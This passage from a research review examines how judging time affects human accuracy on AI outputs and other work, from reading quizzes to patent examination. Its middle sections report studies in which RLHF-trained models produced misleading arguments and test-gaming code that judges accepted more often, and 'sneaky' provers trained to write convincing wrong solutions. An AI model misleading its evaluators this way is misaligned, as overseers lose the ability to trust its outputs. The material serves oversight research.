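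The main gain in quality was in identifying the type of error participants had noticed. The Engage-to-Unlock group correctly classified 90% of the flaws they caught, compared with 78% for the standard chatbot group and 84% for the time-matched group. The difference from the time-matched group was not significant. Across all flawed passages, including those that participants missed, the Engage-to-Unlock group had no significant advantage over either of the other groups.

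Su and colleagues suggest that working out a position first gives people an understanding of the sources, which they can reuse when judging. That would reduce the time they spend rereading without raising the maximum accuracy they can reach. But this explanation doesn't predict that the group without AI, which also had to work out its own arguments, would take 21 minutes to judge the passages.

The comparison with the time-matched group also has weaknesses. The researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays before the chatbot would write text for them, 14 because of a software fault. The comparison with the standard chatbot is more reliable because it was randomised. In it, Engage-to-Unlock cut judging time by 4.8 minutes but added 4.8 minutes of writing, so it would save time overall only if people went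 on to judge more passages about the same sources.

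## Hard questions and persuasive answers: from 45 seconds to half an hour

Judging an answer to a hard question can take many minutes, and few researchers have randomly assigned judging times that long. Most of the evidence comes from comparing hurried people with unhurried ones, or from giving everyone the same time limit and changing what they judge. In both designs, something other than time may explain a difference in accuracy.

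### Skimming a story or reading it

The accuracy gap between hurried and unhurried readers is unusually large on the QuALITY reading questions. Pang and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of 45 online workers who had passed a reading test. Five hurried readers answered each question, with 45 seconds to skim or search the story. Three or five unhurried readers read the whole story and then answered all 20 questions about it. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

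| | Hurried readers | Unhurried readers |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 48.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority vote, all questions | 50.1% | 93.5% |
| Majority vote, hard half | 0% by definition | 89.1% |
| Majority vote, easy half | 100% by definition | 97.0% |

The unhurried majority votes come from three new readers per question on a sample of 367 questions, and their answers were not used to set the gold labels. The 91.2% figure for individual readers is slightly inflated, because those readers helped set the labels.

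The hurried readers' own majority votes define the hard and easy halves, so only the first two rows give a fair idea of how much reading the story helps.

Even there, the hurried and unhurried tasks differed in more than time. Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions, dropping those on which the unhurried readers reached no majority or which most of them called ambiguous or unanswerable. People who check AI answers can't drop the ambiguous cases. If the unhurried readers had guessed on the dropped questions, their majority vote would have scored about 86% overall instead of 93.5%. The researchers also removed workers who scored below 75% in an unhurried round, whereas workers in the hurried task only had to do reasonably well on a few simple control questions. Correct answers earned a 50-cent bonus in the unhurried task and a 20-cent bonus in the hurried one.

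Hurried readers also improved with practice, averaging 39.5% in the first round and 58.4% in the last without any extra time. The questions probably weren't getting easier, since their writers earned bonuses for stumping hurried readers. Pang and colleagues think the readers found better ways to search. Hurried readers scored 83.8% on the control questions, which they could often answer with a single keyword search or a little common sense.

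Hard questions required only slightly more of the text than easy ones. Unhurried readers said a hard question required at least a third of the text 26% of the time, compared with 22% for an easy one. Difficulty varied more with the type of text. About 55% of the questions on fiction were hard, compared with 40% for articles from the magazine *Slate* and 26% for other non-fiction. This may be because readers can find an article's main points by searching for keywords, but often have to work out for themselves why a character in a story did something.

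Unhurried readers spent a little over twice as long on each question as hurried ones, a smaller difference than "45 seconds against an hour" suggests. Hurried workers took 11 to 12 minutes to answer ten questions, or about 70 seconds each, because they could read the question and options before the clock started. Unhurried readers took 50 to 60 minutes to answer 20 questions and rate the quality of each one, or two and a half to three minutes per question. Unhurried answers cost 73 cents each, compared with 33 cents for hurried ones.

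Unhurried reading added so little time per question because one reading of the story served 20 questions. Someone with a single question would have to read for up to 20 minutes before answering it. When preparation takes this long, giving one judge many items about the same source can save more time than shortening each judgement.

### When the judge lacks the knowledge

Readers of QuALITY gained so much from extra time because the evidence they needed was in the story. GPQA, from 2023, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) summarises its human results. People with PhD-level knowledge of the subject answered 65% correctly, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes identified afterwards. Skilled people from outside the subject scored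 only 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on each question with unrestricted web access.

GPQA questions also have four options, so a simple correction for guessing makes these scores comparable with the QuALITY ones. Suppose a person can solve a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

| | Time per question | Accuracy | Share solved (k) |
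|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, hurried readers | 45 seconds with the story | 48.2% | 31% |
| QuALITY, unhurried readers | 2.5 to 3 minutes | 91.2% | 88% |
| GPQA, non-experts | more than 30 minutes | 34% | 12% |

The experts' 65% corresponds to solving 53% of the questions. The non-experts spent at least ten times as long per question as the unhurried readers of QuALITY and solved about one question in eight.

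Missing knowledge limits how much extra time can improve a judge's accuracy. A search engine can supply a fact, but the judge has to know which fact matters and recognise it on the page. Someone who has never studied organic chemistry soon runs out of useful things to check, because they can look up every substance named in a question and still not know which reaction happens first.

Nobody tested the GPQA non-experts with a shorter or longer limit, so we don't know how their accuracy changes with time, and they might have improved with more than half an hour. After half an hour, they scored nine points above guessing. If that was 90% of the gain possible with unlimited time, they would eventually reach 35%. If it was only half, they would reach 43%, still 22 points below the experts. They could match the experts through time alone only if the first half hour had produced less than a quarter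 of the possible gain.

The non-experts would do better after months of study, but by then they would have become experts. For someone hiring judges for questions like these, the choice of person matters more than the time limit.

People answering GPQA questions have to find the answer themselves, while a judge of AI outputs is given an answer and often an explanation. The explanation might contain knowledge the judge lacks, but it might also be wrong in a way that only an expert would notice, so its effect on the judge's accuracy depends partly on how convincing the AI's mistakes are.

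### Persuasive answers under a fixed limit

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF, the training method based on human preferences, makes an AI's mistakes harder to catch. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a QuALITY story or ten minutes to judge a short program, and compared outputs from the same models before and after RLHF.

For the stories, 35 judges (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) saw questions with two options. The AI had chosen one option and written an argument for it, and the judges could consult the story. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students could write their own tests and run the code. No judge saw the same question twice, and the judges didn't know whether the output came from before or after training.

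The researchers trained two versions of the story model to get high scores from a reward model, a second AI that scores outputs. One version's reward model was trained on human judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other's on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot had usually written only two or three simple tests of their own.

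| | Judging errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward based on two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. After the models were trained on judgements of arguments, the judges did worse than chance. For programs, the judges' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and their overall error rate by 14.4. Since the programs were right about as often as before, nearly all of the new errors must have come from judges accepting wrong programs.

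Less effort by the judges doesn't explain why they made more errors after training. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase wasn't limited to a few gullible judges either, since between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors.

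Training made the models' errors harder for judges to find in the time they had. Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant text. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selective evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, whereas some from the trained model passed all three to five tests. One program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's code also had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on running tests than on reading the code.

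If judges found faults at a constant rate, as the exponential detection law assumes, they would have needed roughly 15 minutes per program instead of nine to catch the same share of wrong programs after training as before. For the stories in the top row, they would have needed a little over six minutes instead of three. But a judge who keeps writing the same kind of easy test could spend an hour on a program without finding its fault. Nobody varied the time limits, so it is unclear which description is more accurate.

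The longer limit for stories didn't make these judges more accurate than others who had less time. Before training, they were right 57% to 59% of the time, while workers in the earlier two-option experiment with QuALITY stories, who had only the story and a 90-second limit, were right 63% to 70% of the time. This suggests that a misleading argument can lower accuracy more than an additional minute and a half raises it. The comparison doesn't show that extra time hurts, because the people, questions and scoring all differed (for example, Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection).

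### The dispute over how the model was trained

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examines the code behind the experiment and argues that ordinary RLHF would not have had this effect. During training, the story model received fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story, out of about 5,200 on average. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this was too little to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right, not for reaching the correct answer.

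When Chandna and colleagues tested the starting model, it chose option B 88.5% of the time, so many of its arguments probably defended a guess. The programming setup had a similar but milder problem. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the story training with the reward model based on chatbot preferences. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, and the older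 model or its instructions may also have contributed.

The original researchers replied that they had used flawed rewards deliberately, to imitate supervisors who don't have time to check a long article. They said that many developers also shorten texts during training. They added that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and they stood by their conclusion. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither the shortened stories nor the missing text. They agree that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

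The critics' objections to the training are persuasive, and the experiment is weak evidence of how often normal RLHF produces misleading models. But the critics did not repeat the human study, and their objections mostly don't affect its measurements. People given three or ten minutes accepted many more wrong outputs from the trained models. A better-trained model would make fewer mistakes, but the rerun can't show whether people would catch a larger share of them.

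### Checking arithmetic in 45 seconds

Training can also make outputs easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to judge each AI solution to a grade-school maths problem, without a calculator or scratch paper. They randomly assigned solutions from several versions of the model to 75 judges, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version, and collected 15,983 judgements. The time limit was the same for every version, so the experiment shows how the model's training affects people's ability to judge its solutions in 45 seconds.

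One version of the model received a reward only for reaching the right answer. It became much better at maths, but its solutions grew longer, went through the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. Judges became less accurate and took longer to label the solutions correctly. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

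Because the judges became both slower and less accurate, they can't simply have been trading accuracy for speed. The length of the solutions may have been part of the problem. An adult reads fewer than 200 words in 45 seconds, and judges were warned in the instructions that they might not finish. A longer time limit would probably help much more with a long, clear solution than with one that makes no sense.

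For the alternative, called checkability training, the researchers used a large model to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to check them. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model learned to convince the verifier in two roles. In its helpful role it had to write correct solutions, and in its sneaky role incorrect ones.

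The verifier's training data for the next round then also included the new solutions. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained model's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the version trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

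The sneaky solutions became harder to judge. In a late example, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and puts each flatmate's share at $100 instead of $75. Every other step is sound. A judge can find the mistake in seconds by redoing the division, but may never find it just by reading to see whether the solution makes sense.

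The evidence that people missed more of these late mistakes is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten judges and a one-minute limit, in which everyone saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice would normally make judges better, though, so it can't easily explain a fall in accuracy.

The main results suggest that a developer can sometimes improve quick judgements more cheaply by changing the outputs than by paying for longer checks. But the training required maths problems with known answers, and developers need human judges most where they don't know the answers.

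### Judging the critiques instead of the answer

Wen, Lou and colleagues tried to make judging easier by giving people earlier attempts to compare. On each question, some of the 32 participants, all graduates, gave an answer and explained their reasoning. Others saw two of these answers, criticised them and chose an answer. A third group saw two such critiques as well as the original answers, and also chose an answer. People moved between these stages from question to question.

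Each of the five tests had 64 multiple-choice questions. The time limit was 20 minutes per question at each stage, and the average times below are also per question at each stage.

| Test | Answering alone | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1%, 18.4 min | 58.1%, 17.0 min | 60.9%, 15.8 min |
| Chinese reading | 71.6%, 17.8 min | 78.7%, 13.9 min | 84.4%, 10.3 min |
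| School maths | 66.3%, 14.6 min | 82.5%, 14.6 min | 90.6%, 15.5 min |
| Reasoning about figures | 65.0%, 16.7 min | 75.0%, 16.0 min | 79.7%, 15.0 min |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7%, 16.3 min | 84.4%, 15.5 min | 85.9%, 12.6 min |

Accuracy rose at every stage on every test, and the time per person usually fell. People at the later stages began with work that others had already done. They may also have had more practice, since nobody could criticise answers before someone had written them. A plot of accuracy against these times would therefore wrongly suggest that quicker judging is better.

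A final maths judgement drew on two answers, two critiques and one comparison, which together took about 74 minutes. Five people answering alone would take about as long, and a majority vote among them scored 81.8%, against 90.6% for the final judgement. On the civil-service exam the difference was only 2.3 points. One question is worth 1.6 points at the last stage, so only the larger differences deserve much weight. A further round added two judgements per question, a second one of the two critiques and a third comparing the first two. This raised accuracy to 93.8% in maths and 67.2% in English reading.

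Accuracy on the English test also shows a ceiling. The passages were 400 to 450 words long, which a fluent reader finishes in about two minutes. Participants took 18 minutes to answer one question and explain their choice, yet they were right only about half the time. Few of them had passed this exam, and the rules barred outside references. On the Chinese test, in their own language, they scored 22 points higher in slightly less time. The questions differed too, but lack of time probably doesn't explain the gap.

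A second experiment replaced the human answers and critiques with AI ones. It used harder maths and English questions that the AI models answered better than the participants did. Some average times exceed 20 minutes because the researchers set a deadline for each batch and let participants divide the time themselves.

| Test and AI model | People alone | AI alone | People judging two AI answers | People judging two AI critiques |
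|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8%, 23 min | 46.1% | 53.1%, 23 min | 56.3%, 24 min |
| Maths, larger model | 43.8%, 23 min | 63.3% | 68.8%, 25 min | 70.3%, 21 min |
| English, smaller model | 34.4%, 22 min | 52.3% | 59.4%, 18 min | 67.2%, 18 min |
| English, larger model | 34.4%, 22 min | 65.6% | 67.2%, 17 min | 64.1%, 15 min |

When people saw the larger model's answers, they gained 25 points in maths and spent only two minutes longer. On the English test, they gained more than 25 points and finished sooner. The AI supplied knowledge they lacked, so they were more accurate than they had ever been alone in a similar time.

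People would also have got most of that gain by just accepting an AI answer. Those who judged two answers scored 1.6 to 7.0 points higher than the AI alone, or about one to five questions out of 64. Adding a round in which the AI criticised its own critiques did not reliably help, and people's accuracy fell in three of the four cases.

The choice of questions probably made the judges look more useful than they would be in practice. Wen, Lou and colleagues removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, two AI answers would often disagree, so a judge could tell that at least one was wrong. When a model makes the same error every time, its answers agree, and a judge without the right knowledge may see no reason to spend the remaining time checking them.

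## What records of self-chosen judging time can and cannot show

Any website that collects judgements can also log how long each one takes, so records of self-chosen time are easy to collect. A plot of accuracy against logged time can slope downward even when extra time helps on every item, so it is not a reliable time–accuracy curve.

### Two image studies that seem to disagree

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) found no discernible difference in time between right and wrong answers. But in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, fast answers were close to guesses and slower ones were more accurate.

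| | Boyd and colleagues | *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,560 | 165 |
| Judgements without AI help | More than 22,000 | 4,660 |
| Time per image | At least 10 seconds | 7.3 seconds on average, no minimum |
| Fakes | Faces from six GANs | Hand-picked Midjourney pictures of people |
| Accuracy on fakes | 52% | 52% |
| Accuracy on real photographs | 66% | 56% |

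The two sets of times barely overlap. The shortest time Boyd and colleagues allowed is longer than the average time in the other study, and they discarded work from people who were obviously rushing. Their data therefore can't contain the quick guesses that lowered accuracy among the fastest judgments in the other study. When Kamali and colleagues assigned viewing times at random, most of the improvement came within ten seconds, so accuracy should look fairly flat in a record that starts at ten seconds.

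Comparing how long right and wrong answers took is also a poor way to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Suppose half of all answers are quick and 53% of those are right, while the other half are slow and 60% of those are right. Slow answers then make up 53% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, a difference that is easy to miss on a chart. In Boyd and colleagues' experiment, people averaged about 40 seconds per face over the whole session, but that included time spent drawing around the parts of the face they had based their answers on.

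The images also differed in how hard they were to judge. Boyd and colleagues' subjects caught 94% of the fakes from ProGAN, the oldest generator, but only 25% of those from StyleGAN2. They even judged StyleGAN2 images to be real more often than actual photographs. Extra time may not help much with either generator, because people recognise ProGAN fakes quickly and find StyleGAN2 fakes convincing.

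The evidence that slower answers were better is weaker than it looks. Adrien Pavão, who ran the smaller study, plotted the times of right and wrong answers as two curves, which crossed at about 15 seconds. Pavão took this as a sign that people need to inspect images carefully to do better than chance. But if the curves have equal areas, as such curves normally do, they cross where accuracy equals the study's average of 54%, so the crossing doesn't show when accuracy rises above chance, or 50%. Pavão also found that people with higher scores took longer, but each score came from only 20 images, and luck alone would account for about 60% of the variance in scores.

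### Two reasons for a slow answer

Judges take longer when they are more careful, which tends to make them more accurate, but also when items are harder, which tends to make them less accurate. The table shows two invented judges with equal skill, one more cautious than the other.

| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty judge | 12 seconds, 95% right | 20 seconds, 62% right |
| Careful judge | 17 seconds, 98% right | 33 seconds, 66% right |

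On both kinds of item, judges who take longer are more accurate. But pooling all the answers would make it look as if taking longer reduces accuracy, because about 97% of the answers given within 17 seconds were right, compared with only 64% of the slower ones.

These numbers come from the drift-diffusion model, psychologists' standard account of quick choices. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives a version in which evidence drifts randomly between two barriers, and the judge answers when it reaches either one. Let v be the strength of the evidence, which is low for hard items, and a the distance to each barrier, which is larger for cautious judges. Then:

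- chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))
- average time to decide = (a/v) tanh(av)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. In the example, v is 1.5 for easy items and 0.25 for hard ones, and a is 1 for the hasty judge and 1.3 for the careful one. One unit of time is 20 seconds. Weaker evidence makes answers slower and less accurate, whereas more caution makes them slower and more accurate.

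In this basic version of the model, a judge's right and wrong answers to the same item take equally long on average. A wrong answer occurs when random noise carries the evidence to the wrong barrier. A record could therefore show no difference in time between right and wrong answers, as Boyd and colleagues' did, even if every judge would do better by being more cautious.

In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, people judging at their own pace on phones averaged 3.2 seconds on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and got 80% right, but averaged 2.7 seconds on portraits from Imagen 3 and got 88% right. The same people judged both sets, so the difference can't come from slower people being worse judges. The ChatGPT-4o portraits were harder, which made people slower and less accurate.

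Judging time also depended on the verdict. On phones, people took about half a second longer to correctly identify a real portrait than a fake one. When they were wrong, answering "real" still took longer than answering "AI", but only by 0.2 seconds. A judge who spots an obvious flaw can stop looking early. If one judge says "real" more often than another, their average times may differ for that reason alone.

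Some AI researchers use the link between time and difficulty. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a quick choice between two answers as a sign of a strong preference and a slow one as a sign of a near-tie. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also model choices and times together. These methods use time to learn about the options being compared, which doesn't require knowing whether more time would have changed anyone's choice.

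### When slower answers are better and when they are worse

The largest differences in how time relates to success come from a test of adults' skills. In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) analysed results from 1,020 people in Germany who worked without a time limit. One reading task was to find a fact in a list of preschool rules. The problem-solving tasks required several steps on a simulated computer. In one, people had to find job websites that were free and required no registration.

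Goldhammer and colleagues estimated how the log-odds of a right answer changed with the logarithm of time. The coefficient was −0.61 for reading and +0.56 for problem solving. If the logarithms are natural, taking twice as long went with odds of success about a third lower on a typical reading task and nearly one and a half times as high on a typical problem-solving task.

The coefficient also varied within each subject. These are the examples that the researchers worked out for particular people and tasks:

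| | Skilled person, easy task | Less skilled person, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −1.90 | +0.55 |
| Problem solving | −0.62 | +1.69 |

Their explanation is that skilled people do easy tasks almost automatically and usually quickly, so a long delay is a sign that something has gone wrong. Hard tasks require deliberate steps, and people who skip steps fail. For people checking AI outputs, this suggests that slower answers may be less accurate when the task is spotting a misspelt name and more accurate when it is testing a spreadsheet. Knowing whether the correlation between time and accuracy is positive or negative doesn't help much in deciding whether a judge should slow down.

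Total time can also hide how people spend it. On the job-search task, total time had no significant relation to success among 182 people. When Goldhammer and colleagues split the time up by page, people who spent longer on the two websites that met the conditions were more likely to succeed, while those who spent longer on the search results were less likely to, since that page didn't contain the information they needed. A record of which parts of an AI output a judge looked at would be more useful than total time alone.

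### Slower reading of AI text

Older records of people judging AI text show the same problem. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested whether people could tell news articles written by the model from those written by people.

For each model size, about 80 people took a quiz of 25 articles, each roughly 200 words long. Their accuracy averaged 86% on articles from a deliberately bad model, 76% on those from the smallest GPT-3 model and 52%, barely above chance, on those from the largest. Yet the average time they spent per article rose with model size.

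Readers took longer to judge articles from larger models and still got more of them wrong because those articles were more convincing, not because the extra reading made them worse at judging. A further test on the largest model used articles of about 500 words, revealed in three stages 30 seconds apart to encourage closer reading. Accuracy was again 52%. This test used different people and articles, but the result gives no sign that more careful reading would have helped.

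In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) recorded how long people took to rate short AI answers about climate change. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and low scores took longer than high ones. This is partly because raters had to name a specific problem when they gave a 1 or 2, but the pattern also held among scores of 3 to 5, which required no explanation.

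This reverses the pattern for portraits, where rejecting was quicker. Perhaps raters approved an answer that read well and slowed down only when something bothered them. If so, the answers they approved quickly may be the ones that most need rechecking. We can't tell from the record, because it relates time only to the score a rater gave, not to whether the score was right.

Both records involve models that are long out of date, and newer records don't show how judging time relates to accuracy for more recent models. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) logged response times while people judged news texts from six language models, but they don't report how time related to accuracy. Overall accuracy was close to chance. It rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". If people also speed up during a session, practice and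 tiredness will distort any comparison of fast and slow answers.

That finding is tentative, because the published figures don't fit together. Loth and colleagues report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts, but that many people would have made at least 5,270 judgements. Only people who chose to continue could have judged more than 30 texts, so the late judgements also come from an unusual group.

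Speed can also reflect skill. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories, with median times ranging from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading both stories at 250 words a minute takes 216 seconds, so the fastest median suggests skimming. But when the researchers checked one fast annotator, an English major and professional reader, they found a steady pace with no sign of erratic rushing. Excluding this person changed the results about as much as excluding much slower annotators did. Differences in skill may also explain why slower workers were no more accurate on long stories in the study by Parrish and colleagues.

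### Getting closer to a curve

The obvious remedy is to compare judgements by the same judge and on the same item. Few people judge an item twice, and those who do may remember their first answer. Researchers can instead estimate each judge's skill and each item's easiness from the whole record:

log-odds of a right answer = judge's skill + item's easiness + β × log(time)

Here β is the remaining relation between time and accuracy. The method works only if many judges see each item and each judge sees many items. Pavão's published data have about 39 judgements per image, so someone could try the method on them.

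Even this β doesn't measure the effect of giving people more time. A biologist may be both slow and wrong on an unfamiliar chemistry question for reasons that neither the biologist's general skill nor the question's general difficulty explains. Motivation can shift β in the opposite direction by making people both slower and more careful. Goldhammer and colleagues accounted for differences between people and between tasks, but drew no causal conclusion because they had not controlled how fast people worked.

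In the basic drift-diffusion model, if a judge answered the same question repeatedly, with the same caution and no memory of earlier attempts, the quick and slow answers would be equally accurate. They would differ only in how the evidence happened to arrive. β would therefore be zero, even though the judge would do better by waiting for more evidence. To measure that gain, researchers need something that changes how long the judge is willing to look.

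An outside change in the time available can show how judging time affects accuracy. Suppose a backlog makes judges cut their average time from 60 seconds to 45, and their accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Dividing the three percentage points by 15 seconds gives a gain of 0.2 points per second. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It is valid only if the backlog affects accuracy through time alone, which isn't the case if busy weeks also bring harder items, tired judges or temporary staff.

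The estimate would apply to times between 45 and 60 seconds, and to judges who changed their pace. It wouldn't show the level at which accuracy stops rising, or how accurate judges are at five minutes if nobody takes that long.

A labelling company can avoid much of this guesswork by randomly assigning time limits or minimum times to a small share of its items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 77%, it would need about 3,000 independent judgements under each of two time rules. At a minute or less each, these would take at most about 100 hours.

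## Time allotments in patent examination, code inspection, peer review and radiology

Some professions have rules or advice about how long a review should take. The US patent office allots examiners a set number of hours per application, and code inspection has recommended reading speeds. Research on professional reviewers covers times from a quarter of a second for a chest X-ray to 45 hours for a patent application, a much wider range than in most experiments with AI outputs.

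These reviewers judge human work or medical scans, so only part of the evidence from them applies to AI outputs. The general relationship between how long a trained person searches and how many faults they find should carry over, as should the way a quota changes their decisions. The specific hours probably don't, because AI outputs contain different faults. For example, a human inventor rarely makes up an earlier patent, but a language model may cite one that doesn't exist. Professional reviewers also have years of training, which most paid labellers lack.

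### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, mainly by comparing it with earlier patents and publications, known as prior art. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, including searching for prior art, writing to the applicant and replying to the applicant's arguments. US law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it has to grant the patent. Examiners who are short of time should therefore err toward granting too many patents.

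Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested this prediction on about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications, which dated from March 2001 onwards and had final decisions by July 2012. Each time an examiner is promoted to a higher pay grade, the patent office cuts their hours per application by roughly 10% to 15%. Examiners at grade 14 get about half as long as they had at grade 7.

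The table gives the hours for one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex. The last two columns show how much the grant rate, averaged over all fields, rose above its level at grade 7.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | | |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
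| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 13, with partial authority to sign decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

Nobody assigned the hours at random, but the promotions come close to an experiment. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive better ones. Frakes and Wasserman checked this with two features an examiner can't influence, the applicant's size and whether the applicant had already filed in Europe and Japan. Neither changed much with promotion. They also compared the same examiner at different grades, so the results can't simply reflect lenient examiners being promoted.

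Separating promotion from experience was harder. Examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion, especially from grade 12 upwards, so some could be followed as they gained experience without losing examination time. Their grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell again while they stayed at the same grade. After more than eight years at grade 14, examiners' grant rates were over five percentage points lower than when they arrived. If examiners had just become more lenient with age, their grant rates should have kept rising between promotions. Pay rises within a grade, which don't reduce examination time, produced no similar jump.

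The examiners' work changed as would be expected if they were short of time. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes especially long because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents. Such rejections averaged 45% of all rejections, and their share fell by 5 percentage points between grades 7 and 14. Examiners also seem to have searched less. In the patents they granted, an average of 55% of the cited documents came from the examiner rather than the applicant, and this share fell by 5.1 points, or 2 points after allowing for experience.

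There is no simple way to label a patent as correctly or wrongly granted, so Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the European and Japanese patent offices accepted the same inventions. Those offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Among 172,103 US patents whose applicants had also applied to both offices, both accepted 44% on average. That share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by grade 14 examiners than for those granted by grade 7 examiners.

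By a rough estimate from these figures, which assumes that applications filed abroad followed the same pattern as the rest, both foreign offices accepted about half of the patents granted at grade 7, but less than a quarter of the additional ones granted at grade 14. Longer examination therefore seems to stop mainly weak applications, although some of those it stops may deserve a patent. The foreign offices judge more slowly but also make mistakes, so their decisions do not prove that a patent is valid.

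The gains from longer examination seem to shrink as time increases. After adjustment for examiners' experience, cutting the time allotted for compound tools from 19.7 to 13.8 hours raised the grant rate by 4.9 percentage points, and cutting it from 13.8 to 10.2 hours raised it by another 5.4. Each hour therefore made nearly twice as much difference in the shorter range, but there was no sign that extra time stopped mattering in the longer one. The evidence for shrinking gains is tentative, because the pattern disappears without the adjustment for experience and because most examiners leave the lowest grades within a year.

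Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling all examiners' hours would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 percentage points, or roughly 40,000 to 100,000 fewer patents a year. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports their later estimate of 19 points. They also calculated that giving every examiner the hours allotted at grade 7 would save more in lawsuits than it would cost in wages. This applies Lijo's comparison between minutes of checking and the later cost of a missed error to a whole government agency.

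The main reason for doubt is that supervisors may check senior examiners less, which would let them take less care. Examiners formally gain the power to sign decisions alone in the last two steps of the table. But the grant rate also rose at earlier promotions, before examiners gained this power, and the rejections that take longest declined most. Examiners who were simply taking less care would have little reason to drop those in particular. Supervisors could still have informally reduced their checks at every promotion, as Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge.

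AI may now be reducing the time examiners have for each application by increasing the number of applications. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites this figure and draws on Frakes and Wasserman to argue that review becomes more lenient when submissions outgrow the time available. In Naito's model, if the amount of reviewing needed grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. The 30% rate is an assumption, and one month's surge isn't enough to establish it.

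### Lines of code per hour

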